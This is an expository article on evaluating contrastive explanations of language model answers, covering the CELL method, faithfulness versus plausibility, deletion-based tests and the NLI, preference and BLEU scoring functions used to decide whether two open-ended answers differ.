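# Evaluating contrastive explanations of language model answers in open-ended text and chatbot conversations

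## What a contrastive explanation of a language model's answer is

A contrastive explanation of a language model's answer consists of two prompts and the model's responses to them. One prompt is what the user wrote. The other is the same text with a few words changed, and the response to it differs from the original response in some respect that matters to the user. Someone who offers this pair as an explanation is claiming that the model gave its answer because of the prompt's wording, and would have answered differently if the wording had been slightly different. Researchers first built such explanations for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, and more recently for systems that reply in free text, such as chatbots. Explanations of free-text replies are harder to judge because the replies to two different prompts nearly always differ in some way.

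A language model takes a text, the *prompt*, and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. To produce a *response*, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. It usually picks by *sampling*, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The *temperature* T controls how random the draws are. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only other candidate 20%. The first token is then drawn 99.6% of the time at T = 0.25 and about 69% of the time at T = 1.75. A response may involve hundreds of draws, and one unusual token early on can change everything after it.

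Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. With *black-box access*, the investigator can only send prompts and read what the model returns. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), which describes an explanation toolkit from IBM Research, distinguishes the strict case, where the investigator sees only text, from a "dark-grey-box" case, where the probabilities of the output tokens are also available. White-box methods use the model's internals, such as the gradients that show how a small change in the input would change the output. Explanations made by editing the prompt need only text, so they work on any model that a user can query.

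### Why this rather than that

The idea of explaining by contrast comes from the philosophy of science. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from a causal model, on which we explain a phenomenon by giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and most of them don't explain it. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a fire. The oxygen and the spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it. One could try to say that the spark explains the fire because it is a change, whereas the oxygen is a standing condition.

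Another way to choose which cause to cite is to contrast what happened with an alternative. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. The foil determines which causes are worth citing, though the causes themselves stay the same. Oxygen doesn't explain why a fire broke out in this workshop rather than the one next door, since both workshops had it. But it does explain why a fire broke out today in a chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, when the same sparks did no harm yesterday.

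A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the foils are the labels it didn't choose. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2022) studies such models, including one that sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci-Tech. When the classifier labels an item Sci-Tech, the paper's method looks for a fluent version, with as few edits as possible, that the classifier labels Business. The words that had to change are the answer to "why Sci-Tech rather than Business?"

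Researchers call an edited input a *counterfactual* if it changes the label and a *semifactual* if it doesn't. A semifactual is useful because it points to something the label does not depend on. People may disagree about whether an edit was small or natural, but anyone can check whether the label changed by reading the new one.

### When the answer is free text

Ronny Luss and Amit Dhurandhar, who helped develop that classifier method, later adapted the approach to text generators. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024, last revised February 2025) present what they believe to be the first contrastive explanation methods for large language models that need only black-box access. They observe that with a generator "there is no class prediction to explain". One can instead ask why the model gave a particular response to a prompt. The foil is then any other response that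 differs from it in the right way, and someone has to define which differences count.

Their formal statement of the problem puts that decision into a function:

> minimise f(x₀, x) over edited prompts x,
> subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ.

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is a candidate edit of it, and LLM(x₀) and LLM(x) are the model's responses to them. The function f measures how far apart the prompts are. A natural choice is the edit distance, the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the original. The *scoring function* g takes the original prompt and both responses and measures how much the new response differs from the old one in a respect the user chooses, such as whether it contradicts the old response or answers the question less well. The *threshold* δ is the minimum score at which the two responses count as different. The problem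 is to find the smallest edit to the prompt that gives a score of at least δ. The solution x is the *contrastive prompt*, and LLM(x) is the *contrastive response*.

The classifier is a special case. If g is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree, and δ is 1, the formula gives the smallest edit that changes the label. Free text has no labels, so the user must choose g and δ to define when two answers differ enough. An unsuitable g or a δ that is too low yields pairs that satisfy the formula without explaining anything.

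IBM's *CELL Quick Start*, a tutorial for the software, gives a complete example with all four texts. The model is flan-t5-large, which is small by current standards, and the prompt is "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" The model answers "Airline". The search then replaces "way" with "price", and the model answers "$1,099". Changing one word in thirteen gives an edit distance of about 0.08. The scoring function here is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Its output changes from neutral to contradiction, the score passes the threshold of 0.5, and the search stops. According to this explanation, the model answered "Airline" because the prompt contained "way" rather than "price".

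Luss and colleagues open their paper with two examples in which a small edit to the prompt changes the response enough to count as a contrast. The first edit shortens "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism". The second replaces "worst" with "most important" in a question about the worst part of the model's job.

They are not equally informative, though. Deleting "right-wing" leaves the subject of the prompt roughly the same, so if the response depends on that qualifier, the reader has learned something about the model that she could not have guessed from the prompt alone. Changing "worst" to "most important" produces a different question, which any competent respondent, human or machine, would answer differently, so the pair mainly confirms that the adjective affects the model's response. Both satisfy the formula equally well, because f counts words and does not measure whether the edited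 prompt is still the same question.

The examples in IBM's documentation mostly resemble the "worst" case. IBM's longer tutorial, *CELL for Natural Language Generation*, uses a prompt requesting the most popular activities for elementary school children. Its scoring function is a model of human preference that rates how well a response answers the original prompt.

| Edit to the prompt | Original response | Contrastive response | Score |
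|---|---|---|---|
| "way" to "price" (flan-t5-large) | Airline | $1,099 | neutral to contradiction |
| "popular activities" to "important foods", and "What" deleted (flan-t5-large) | play dough | a balanced diet | preference decreased |
| "for children" to "online" (flan-t5-large) | play dough | wikihow | preference decreased |
| "popular activities" to "popular books", and "What" deleted (granite-3.3-8b-instruct) | a list of five activities, among them reading and sports | a list of children's book titles | preference increased |

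IBM acknowledges in its commentary that the edits make "a different inquiry". The scoring function takes the original question x₀ as an input but not the edited question x, so it rates the contrastive response as a reply to a question the model was not answering. "A balanced diet" is a sensible reply about foods but a poor one about activities, so the preference score falls. The function uses the original question because the user wants to know about the answer to that question, but this means almost any change of topic will count as a contrast. In the last row, the preference model rated a list of book titles as a better answer to a question about activities than a list of activities, which suggests that the score can change for reasons that have little to do with what the user meant by "different".

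Two rows of the table also share a model, a prompt, a scoring function and a threshold, but give different reasons for the answer "play dough". The tutorial used a different search procedure for each, and IBM notes that different searches may return different explanations. The "foods" edit was not the smallest available, since it makes three changes in twelve words, an edit distance of 0.25, while the "online" edit makes two, or about 0.17. The formula requires the smallest edit, but a search that stops at the first edit over the threshold may not find it. Several edits of the same minimum size may also each change the response. It is therefore safer to read a contrastive explanation as one reason for the answer, not necessarily the only one.

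Under sampling, LLM(x) is a single draw from many possible responses, whereas a classifier's label is fixed. The temperatures in Luss and colleagues' paper run from 0.25 to 1.75, and the arithmetic above shows that chance has a slight effect at the low end of this range and a considerable one at the high end. IBM's tutorials fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, so that readers can reproduce the printed example by running the code again. The printed example doesn't show whether another seed would also have produced "Airline".

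### Attribution and next-word contrasts

People easily confuse contrasts between whole responses with two other kinds of explanation that also connect a model's output to the wording of its prompt.

An *attribution* gives each part of the prompt a weight for its influence on the response. Wei and colleagues give an example from a method called Token Highlighter. The prompt's three sentences tell the model to play a warrior who trains recruits, to teach them to defend themselves, and to explain how they can cause physical harm to attackers. The method uses gradients to measure how strongly each sentence affects the likelihood that the model begins by agreeing to help. The request about physical harm gets 0.190, the opening sentence 0.152 and the middle one 0.136, so the request carries the most weight, though not by much. An attribution contains no second response, so it doesn't show what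 the model would have replied to a different request. But it covers the whole prompt, while a contrastive pair covers only the words that changed.

*Token-level contrast* also uses weights but adds a foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why a model chose one next token instead of another. Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution often puts most of the weight on the last word, "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking". The weight shifts to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

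The simplest of their three methods erases one input token at a time. Write q(y | x) for the model's score for next token y given input x, with y_t for the target (the token it chose), y_f for the foil, and x₋ᵢ for the input without its i-th token. The weight of that token is then

> [q(y_t | x) − q(y_t | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(y_f | x) − q(y_f | x₋ᵢ)],

which is the support the token lends to the target minus the support it lends to the foil. Suppose that erasing "from" costs "barking" and "crying" four points each. The weight of "from" is zero, however much the sentence needs it. If erasing "dog" costs "barking" three points and "crying" one, "dog" gets a weight of two.

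Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. They wrote rules to pick out the word that determines the correct form, such as "Katherine" for the choice of "herself" over "himself". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive weights agreed with the rules better overall than ordinary weights, which did not always beat random numbers. This is good evidence that a foil makes an attribution more precise, but weaker evidence about what the model relies on, because the rules reflect what a linguist expects it to rely on.

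In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also ask why a model chose the target over the foil, but they replace gradients, which they consider too rough an approximation. In one variant, they read the model's predictions at each position in the prompt and weight each word by how much it widens the gap between target and foil. For the prompt "Amanda was respected by some", they attribute the choice of "waitresses" over "waitress" to "some", and the choice of a person over "pictures" to "respected".

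These methods are hard to apply to a reply of several paragraphs, because they need the model's probabilities or its internals and explain one token at a time. A refusal and a helpful answer may both begin with "I", and no single later token separates them. The user must also name the foil in advance, which is easy for "himself" and "herself" but nearly impossible for an essay. With CELL, she only has to specify the respect in which the answers should differ, and the search finds a foil that she may never have thought of. Luss and colleagues call the resulting pairs contrastive, but Yin and Neubig would call them counterfactual. Yin and Neubig use "contrastive" only for explaining why the model gave one output instead of another, and "counterfactual" for explaining how to change the input to get the other output.

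The two kinds of contrast differ in substance as well as vocabulary. "Barking" and "crying" are alternative outcomes of one event, because the model could produce only one of them in that place. A pair of prompts involves two events, each with its own outcome. One question of this second kind that philosophers have long discussed is why Smith, rather than Jones, got paresis, a late consequence of syphilis. Both men could have developed it, or neither. The usual answer is that Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not. This is a good answer even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. It identifies a difference between the two men without showing that Smith was likely to develop paresis. Likewise, a contrastive explanation of a chatbot's reply can identify a real difference between two prompts without showing how likely the original reply was.

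## What the word "because" claims: faithfulness and the weaker properties mistaken for it

The definition of a contrastive explanation in *CELL your Model* depends on the word "because". It says that a model gave its reply "because if the prompt was slightly modified" it would have given a reply that contradicts the first one or is less preferable. Barring a copying error, the pair offered as evidence is a true record of two calls to the model, so it is not immediately obvious how it could misrepresent anything. The pair contains no estimated weights, which are what can make an attribution wrong. It also doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasons, which can be wrong because nothing ties that account to how the model produced the answer.

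The phrase "would have" causes the trouble, because the investigator knows what the model returned on two occasions, while the sentence is about what it would return on others. How far the sentence goes beyond those two observations depends on how the reader interprets it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case, because she then believes she knows what the prediction is based on.

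Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody can test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only compare it with what they expect. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted words more and do better at their task, though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's decision. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a lay reader may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms even though a doctor would spot flaws in its reasoning.

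Contrastive pairs can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. One of the conversations in *CELL your Model* concerns a roommate who is harming themself. The search edits an earlier turn by the assistant, the next reply becomes less urgent, and Luss and colleagues conclude that the statement about self-harm was "the cause of the original urgency". Most people would expect a mention of self-harm to produce an urgent reply, so the conclusion is plausible before anyone has looked at the evidence, and readers have little reason to ask whether a second run would give the same result. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output. If it does so every time, a pair that differs by one comma is faithful but implausible, because few readers would accept a comma as a reason.

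No record of prompts and responses could show that an explanation matches a model's "reasoning process". Black-box methods are better suited to a weaker standard, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what the explanation picks out. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) also defines faithfulness through observable behaviour, because nobody has a set of truly faithful explanations to compare with. Even Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and the two will therefore differ for some inputs. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, which may vary between models, tasks or regions of the input space.

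### Five claims in one pair

A reader who accepts a contrastive explanation may be accepting any of five claims.

| Claim | What the reader believes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Occurrence | This edit was once followed by a different response | The pair itself |
| 2. Reliability | The edit makes a different response more likely | Repeated samples from both prompts |
| 3. Content | The change of meaning has this effect, and a mere rewording would not | Control edits, which reword the prompt but keep its meaning |
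| 4. Scope | The same change has the same effect in related prompts | Correct predictions of the model's responses to other prompts |
| 5. Mechanism | The model's internal computation uses the content that the edit changed | Measurements of the model's internals, and interventions on them |

The pair alone establishes only occurrence, and only if the scoring function is right to count the two responses as different.

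Reliability and content are claims about probabilities. With the original response held fixed, let p₀ be the chance that a fresh response to the unedited prompt scores above the threshold when compared with it. Let p₁ be the same chance for the edited prompt, and p_c the chance for a control edit. Reliability means that p₁ is well above p₀, and content means that p₁ is also well above p_c. A single pair shows only that p₁ is greater than zero. If p₁ is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.35, the pair is genuine but the edit makes almost no difference, since the original prompt would give a different answer more than a third of the time anyway. If p₁ and p_c are both 0.80 while p₀ is 0.10, the response depends on the wording, but not on the meaning of the words that the explanation picks out. Both claims are matters of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

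Scope matters because people seldom want to know about only one prompt. A user who asks why a chatbot gave a cautious answer usually wants to know when it will do so again, and one pair is only one example of the prompts she has in mind.

A claim about mechanism is of a different kind, though a weak version follows from reliability, because if changing a word reliably changes the response, the word had some effect inside the model. But readers usually have something stronger in mind. In the roommate case, they would suppose that the model represents the danger to a person and responds to that. A model that had merely learned to reply urgently after certain phrases could produce the same pair. Paraphrases would help to tell the two apart, because the model that learned phrases should respond less urgently when a user describes the danger in unfamiliar words. But two models that respond alike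 to every prompt will yield the same pairs, even if they work differently inside.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that many evaluations of explanations rely on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. They cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic another model's predictions while giving different explanations. A search that sees only responses would pass this test almost automatically because, apart from random variation in sampling, it treats two models with identical behaviour identically. Passing is therefore no evidence about mechanism, and anyone making a claim about mechanism has to look inside the model.

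### Redundant causes, changed questions and false rules

Suppose a prompt contains two phrases, and the model refuses to answer if either is present. Deleting only one leaves the other in place, so the model still refuses, even though its response depends on the phrases. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) reports the usual account, in which two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome. No member of such a set is a *but-for* cause, one without which the outcome would not have happened.

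*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) illustrates the problem with two rocks that shatter a bottle. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The paper describes such redundancy as very common among components inside neural networks, and argues that methods which switch off single components probably miss many of the parts that matter. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't guarantee getting the mechanism right. The same logic applies to phrases in a prompt, though it doesn't show how often real prompts contain redundant phrases.

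The remedy is to test the phrases together as well as separately.

| Phrases in the prompt | Response |
|---|---|
| A and B | refusal |
| A only | refusal |
| B only | refusal |
| neither | answer |

A contrastive explanation that pairs the top row with the bottom one is faithful if it means that the refusal depended on at least one of the phrases being present. A reader may easily take it to mean that both were needed, which the middle rows refute. Someone who saw only the first two rows and reported that B was irrelevant because removing it changed nothing would be wrong about the model.

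The simpler of the two searches in *CELL your Model* can reach the bottom row, but may make irrelevant edits on the way. It tries replacing each piece of the prompt in turn, keeps the highest-scoring replacement and repeats the process on the remaining pieces. In this example no single replacement has much effect on the refusal, so the early choices are close to arbitrary. The search may change several harmless words before it has replaced both phrases, and all these changes appear in the finished pair as the reason.

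Even without redundancy, one answer can have several explanations, as "play dough" did in IBM's tutorial. Jacovi and Goldberg identify another assumption under which this would count against the method, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A faithful method should then explain the same answer in the same way each time. That seems too strict for contrasts, because an answer can depend on both "popular activities" and "for children", and pairs that change different words can each be correct about the effect of those words.

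An edit that asks a different question, such as changing "worst" to "most important", can give a faithful explanation that is of little use. The edit's effect is probably reliable, due to the content, and the same for many similar questions. Luss and colleagues present this pair as showing the effects of guardrails, the restrictions that keep a model away from certain kinds of answer. That may be right, but a model with no guardrails, which simply answered whatever question it got, could produce a very similar pair. Supporting the guardrail reading would require showing that the model avoids negative questions about its own job in a way that it doesn't avoid them about, say, a nurse's job.

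Readers can also draw a false rule from a true dependence. The model that called political trends complex when asked about "right-wing conservatism" gave the opposite answer when the prompt mentioned only "conservatism". A reader might conclude that the model becomes noncommittal about the right in particular. Suppose it is just as noncommittal about "left-wing socialism", and any label of this kind has the effect. The pair is then faithful as an account of this prompt, but the reader's rule is wrong. Whether the explanation is to blame depends on its wording. "The model gave this answer because the prompt contained 'right-wing'" is true in the example. "The model avoids right-wing topics" suggests that it treats the left differently, which nobody tested. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging faithfulness by region of the input space. Whoever offers the explanation can therefore state which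 prompts it is supposed to cover, and the evidence then has to come from those prompts.

### Deletion tests for attributions

Researchers already had a standard way to test attributions for faithfulness, which is to delete the words that supposedly matter and see whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two measures for classifiers. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x, and r for the *rationale*, the words that the explanation marks as important. Then

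> comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),
> sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed from the text, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. Suppose a model is 90% confident on the full text, 30% without the rationale and 85% with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, which makes the rationale look faithful. When an attribution weights every word, DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and average the results. They also report scores for random weights as a comparison.

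Their results show that a more plausible explanation is not always more faithful. On film reviews, where their classifier was very accurate, they compared the model's own attention weights with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. The attention weights agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, while random weights scored 0.058. On articles about clinical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the annotators and no other method exceeded 0.016, yet deleting the words with the most attention had no more effect than deleting random ones. The film reviews are the better evidence, however, because the classifier performed poorly on the clinical trial articles.

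Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) adapted both measures to generated text in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They take a target sentence from the response and the prompt sentences that an attribution method identifies as responsible for it. *Generative sufficiency* is how well a new response preserves the target sentence when the prompt contains only the selected sentences. *Generative comprehensiveness* is how well a new response preserves it when the prompt contains everything else. Both measure what is preserved, whereas DeYoung and colleagues measured what the model loses, so a faithful attribution should have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. Rezaee and colleagues call sufficiency minus comprehensiveness the faithfulness gap.

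They asked models to write biographies from lists of facts and measured the target sentence's survival in three ways: whether the new text entails it according to an NLI model, how similar in meaning the closest new sentence is to it (the cosine similarity of their numerical representations), and how probable it is under the altered prompt. The gaps for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as follows.

| Attribution method | NLI | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
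|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and colleagues' own | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, black-box version | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Random selection ranks last on every measure, so the measures do detect something. But string matching, which just looks for wording shared by the prompt and response, ranks anywhere from third to first depending on the measure. Rezaee and colleagues treat the NLI score as the gold standard and attribute string matching's high scores on the other two measures to overlapping words. They may be right, but then which explanation counts as more faithful depends on the measure chosen.

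Comprehensiveness was also higher than one would hope. No black-box method brought it below 0.4 on the NLI measure, which Rezaee and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to write plausible text from stored knowledge after the relevant facts are removed. Another possible explanation is the scoring, which ignores the NLI model's neutral class and forces a choice between entailment and contradiction. A biography that omits the fact can therefore still get a middling score.

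### Why these tests do not fit contrasts

Neither version of the tests transfers to contrastive explanations. A contrast replaces words, so there is no rationale to delete or keep. If the replaced word were treated as the rationale, the comprehensiveness test in the New York example would send the model a question with "way" missing, and the sufficiency test would send only the word "way". Deletion tests also measure how much support the original response loses, but not which response takes its place, which is what a contrast is about.

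A more natural test is to run the edited prompt and check that the output changes. Doi and colleagues do this for classifiers. They ask a model to edit a text so that its own label for it will flip, then give the model the edited text in a separate session, and count the explanation as faithful if the label flips. They hold the number of edited words fixed when comparing models, because a model could otherwise pass by rewriting the whole text. Models can fail this test because they must name the edit before anyone tries it, and they often do. With one-word edits on a sentiment task, 17% of the explanations from Tulu-2 7B and 30% of those from Tulu-2 13B passed. Training on constructed examples raised these rates to 24% and 60%.

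The same check is much weaker for CELL. CELL tries many edits and reports one that was followed by a different response, so checking for a different response only repeats the criterion used to choose the edit. The flip rate therefore measures how often the search succeeds, not the share of explanations that are faithful. Testing an explanation requires fresh responses that were not used in the search.

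One lesson from the deletion tests also applies to contrastive explanations. When phrases A and B are each enough to cause a refusal, removing only A has no effect, so its comprehensiveness (in DeYoung and colleagues' sense) is zero. But A alone also produces the refusal, so its sufficiency is perfect. Together, the two scores show that the phrases are redundant. A search for contrasts only looks for edits that change the original response. To detect redundancy, an investigator would also have to keep one phrase while changing the others.

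### Unnatural text and stored knowledge

Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly to testing faithfulness by altering a model's input. Their opinion paper reports no experiments and is about the explanations that models write for their own answers, but its objections apply to any method that edits prompts. Two of them are that such tests ignore the variation between runs of the same prompt and the sensitivity of models to trivial changes in format. Repeated sampling and control edits can answer these two by providing evidence of reliability and content. The other two objections, that altered text may be unnatural and that models may answer from stored knowledge, need a different reply.

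Deleting or masking words produces text that people seldom write, and a model may refuse to answer it. Synthetic edits may also contain hidden patterns that the model uses. In either case, the response would change for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the edit. *CELL your Model* masks words and has another model, T5-large, fill the gaps to keep its prompts realistic. This helps, but two of the contrasts in IBM's tutorial still drop the opening "What" of a question.

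Unnatural text weakens some of the five claims more than others. Users do send chatbots broken sentences, and if a model reliably refuses a certain broken sentence, its behaviour depends on how that sentence reads. But the investigator can't assume that the result extends to well-formed prompts, or that the meaning of the changed words caused it. Control edits that are equally awkward but keep the original meaning would show whether the awkwardness was responsible.

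Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that models may use stored knowledge to predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been deleted, or to answer questions that lack the necessary information. They take this as a reason to distrust deletion tests, but they also concede that if an explanation attributes the answer to certain words, and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation is unfaithful and the test has correctly detected this.

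This reply works only when stored knowledge is the sole cause of the answer, but the prompt may also be a cause, with either one enough to produce the answer. Suppose a prompt states that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then asks for the capital. Deleting the statement changes nothing because the model can answer without it, but the statement may still have influenced the original answer. A contrast can be more informative than a deletion here. If the investigator replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" and the model reliably answers "Sydney", its answer depends on the prompt. If it still answers "Canberra", stored knowledge has overridden the prompt. However, a model that follows the prompt when it conflicts with stored knowledge may not have relied on the prompt when the two agreed. More edited prompts would not settle whether it did, because that is a question about mechanism.

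## Measuring whether two open-ended answers differ

Short answers such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" are easy to tell apart. When two answers run to several paragraphs, the investigator uses a scoring function to decide whether they differ, and the search uses the same function to choose among edits. Changing the function can therefore change both the explanation produced for the same response and how good that explanation is judged to be.

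In Rezaee and colleagues' biography experiments, the choice of measure changed the ranking of attribution methods and could reverse the sign of a result. When Gemma-2-9B wrote the biographies, its own account of which facts mattered had the widest faithfulness gap of any black-box method under the NLI measure (0.289), but a negative gap under cosine similarity (−0.065).

### The three scores in CELL

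*CELL your Model* defines three scoring functions. The *contradiction* score uses an NLI model, nli-deberta-v3-base. With y₁ for the original response and y₂ for the new one, it is

> contradiction = p₂ − p₁,

where p₂ is the probability, according to the NLI model, that y₂ contradicts y₁, and p₁ is the probability that y₁ contradicts itself. (This p₁ is unrelated to the p₁ used earlier for the chance that an edited prompt gives a different answer.) If p₂ is 0.80 and p₁ is 0.05, the score is 0.75.

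Since a text seldom contradicts itself, p₁ should be close to zero. Subtracting it corrects for contradictions that the NLI model falsely detects, but not for variation between samples. For example, a user might ask whether to confront a friend, and the model might answer yes in two samples out of three and no in the third. If y₁ is a "yes", p₁ will be near zero, because the NLI model compares that "yes" only with itself. Accounting for sampling variation requires comparing y₁ with fresh responses to the unedited prompt, which measures the noise floor.

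Subtracting p₁ can also make some responses harder to explain than others. The NLI model may classify an original response as inconsistent because it sets out both sides of a dispute. If p₁ is 0.40, no new response can score above 0.60, whereas with a blunt original response the score can get close to 1. The same threshold is therefore harder to reach when the original response is balanced.

The *preference* score comes from SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl, a language model trained to predict how helpful a response is to a given prompt. CELL normalises the predictions for the two responses so that they act as probabilities, then takes the difference. If the original response gets 0.70 and the new one 0.30, preference has fallen by 0.40. The sign shows the direction of the change, but users who only care about its size can take the absolute value. Normalising discards the overall level of helpfulness,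 so two poor answers can differ by as much as a good one and a mediocre one.

The third score is for summaries of documents, where the prompt is long. It uses BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts that counts shared words and short runs of words and goes from 0 to 1. If a is the BLEU overlap of the two prompts and b that of the two responses,

> summary score = 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b).

The score is high when the prompts are similar but the responses differ. The paper uses weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to emphasise the responses.

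Zero means something different on each of these scales.

| Score | Value when neither prompt nor response changes | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0 | The new response is no more likely to contradict the original than the original is to contradict itself |
| Preference | 0 | The two responses are equally helpful, however much they differ |
| Summary | 0.2 | The two prompts share no wording, and the responses are identical |

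Only the first two have a natural starting point at "no difference". The summary score starts at 0.2. For a long document, changes to the prompt barely move it, because replacing a word or two leaves *a* close to 1, so in practice the threshold is a limit on *b*.

In an example with invented numbers, an edited prompt overlaps with the original at a = 0.9, and its response overlaps with the original response at b = 0.3. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. If the investigator instead resends the *unedited* prompt, a = 1, and sampling might produce a summary with b = 0.35. The score is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, both pairs would count as contrasts, though the second contains no edit. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when the prompt is unedited and its second response shares no wording with the first.

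That second response need not even differ in meaning. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example of two replies that make the same medical recommendation: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Standard BLEU multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs. Here three of five words match, two of four pairs and one of three triples, but neither of the two four-word runs, so the product is zero. Unless the software smooths the counts to avoid an exact zero, as some does, the summary score for this pair under an unchanged prompt would be 1. Longer texts are less likely to have a BLEU score of exactly zero, but BLEU still counts paraphrase as change.

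### Contradictions between long answers

The contradiction score should cope better with paraphrase, because two ways of making the same recommendation don't contradict each other. But most answers that do differ don't contradict each other either, so the score can miss real differences. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) used an NLI model to compare language models' answers with human reference answers to the same questions. For every model tested, between 86% and 90% of the pairs came out as neutral and fewer than 7% as contradictions. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models paraphrase and add related content. The NLI model may also return "neutral" when it can't match up two long texts, and the percentages alone don't rule that out.

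A search for contradictions will miss many edits that change the answer. If adding "I am 70" to a question about exercise makes the model recommend swimming rather than running, a user would probably call that a different answer, but the two recommendations are compatible. However, a high contradiction score, if correct, is unlikely to come from a change in wording or emphasis alone.

How often it is correct depends on the NLI model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that such models do reasonably well on test items similar to their training data but remain far below humans on general inference, especially where it requires specialised knowledge. In one comparison it reports, three fine-tuned models scored between 73 and 76 out of 100, and the better of two prompted language models, Llama-2, scored 52. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so its score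 is weak evidence about current models. The fine-tuned models' scores are more relevant to CELL, which uses a fine-tuned NLI model.

A modest error rate does more harm in a search than in a single comparison. Suppose the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction for 5% of pairs, and the search tries 50 edits, none of which changes the answer's meaning. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false contradiction is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real errors are probably correlated, since all the comparisons involve the same original response, so the true figure could be much lower. But the search always keeps the edit with the highest score, so it tends to select the NLI model's mistakes along with the real contrasts. Two safeguards are reading the winning pair, which takes little time, and rescoring it with a second NLI model.

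Length adds a further difficulty. NLI corpora typically pair short sentences. In the Stanford NLI corpus, for example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A chatbot's reply may contain fifteen claims, and comparing each with fifteen claims in another reply takes 225 comparisons. CELL avoids these comparisons by giving the NLI model both complete responses. *IUQ* (2026), which tries to detect claims that a model has made up in a long answer, avoids them by replacing the NLI model with a language model. It questions the model that wrote the answer about each claim, then prompts the same model to estimate what percentage of its earlier claims the new replies contradict. This takes far fewer calls, but the model judges its own text.

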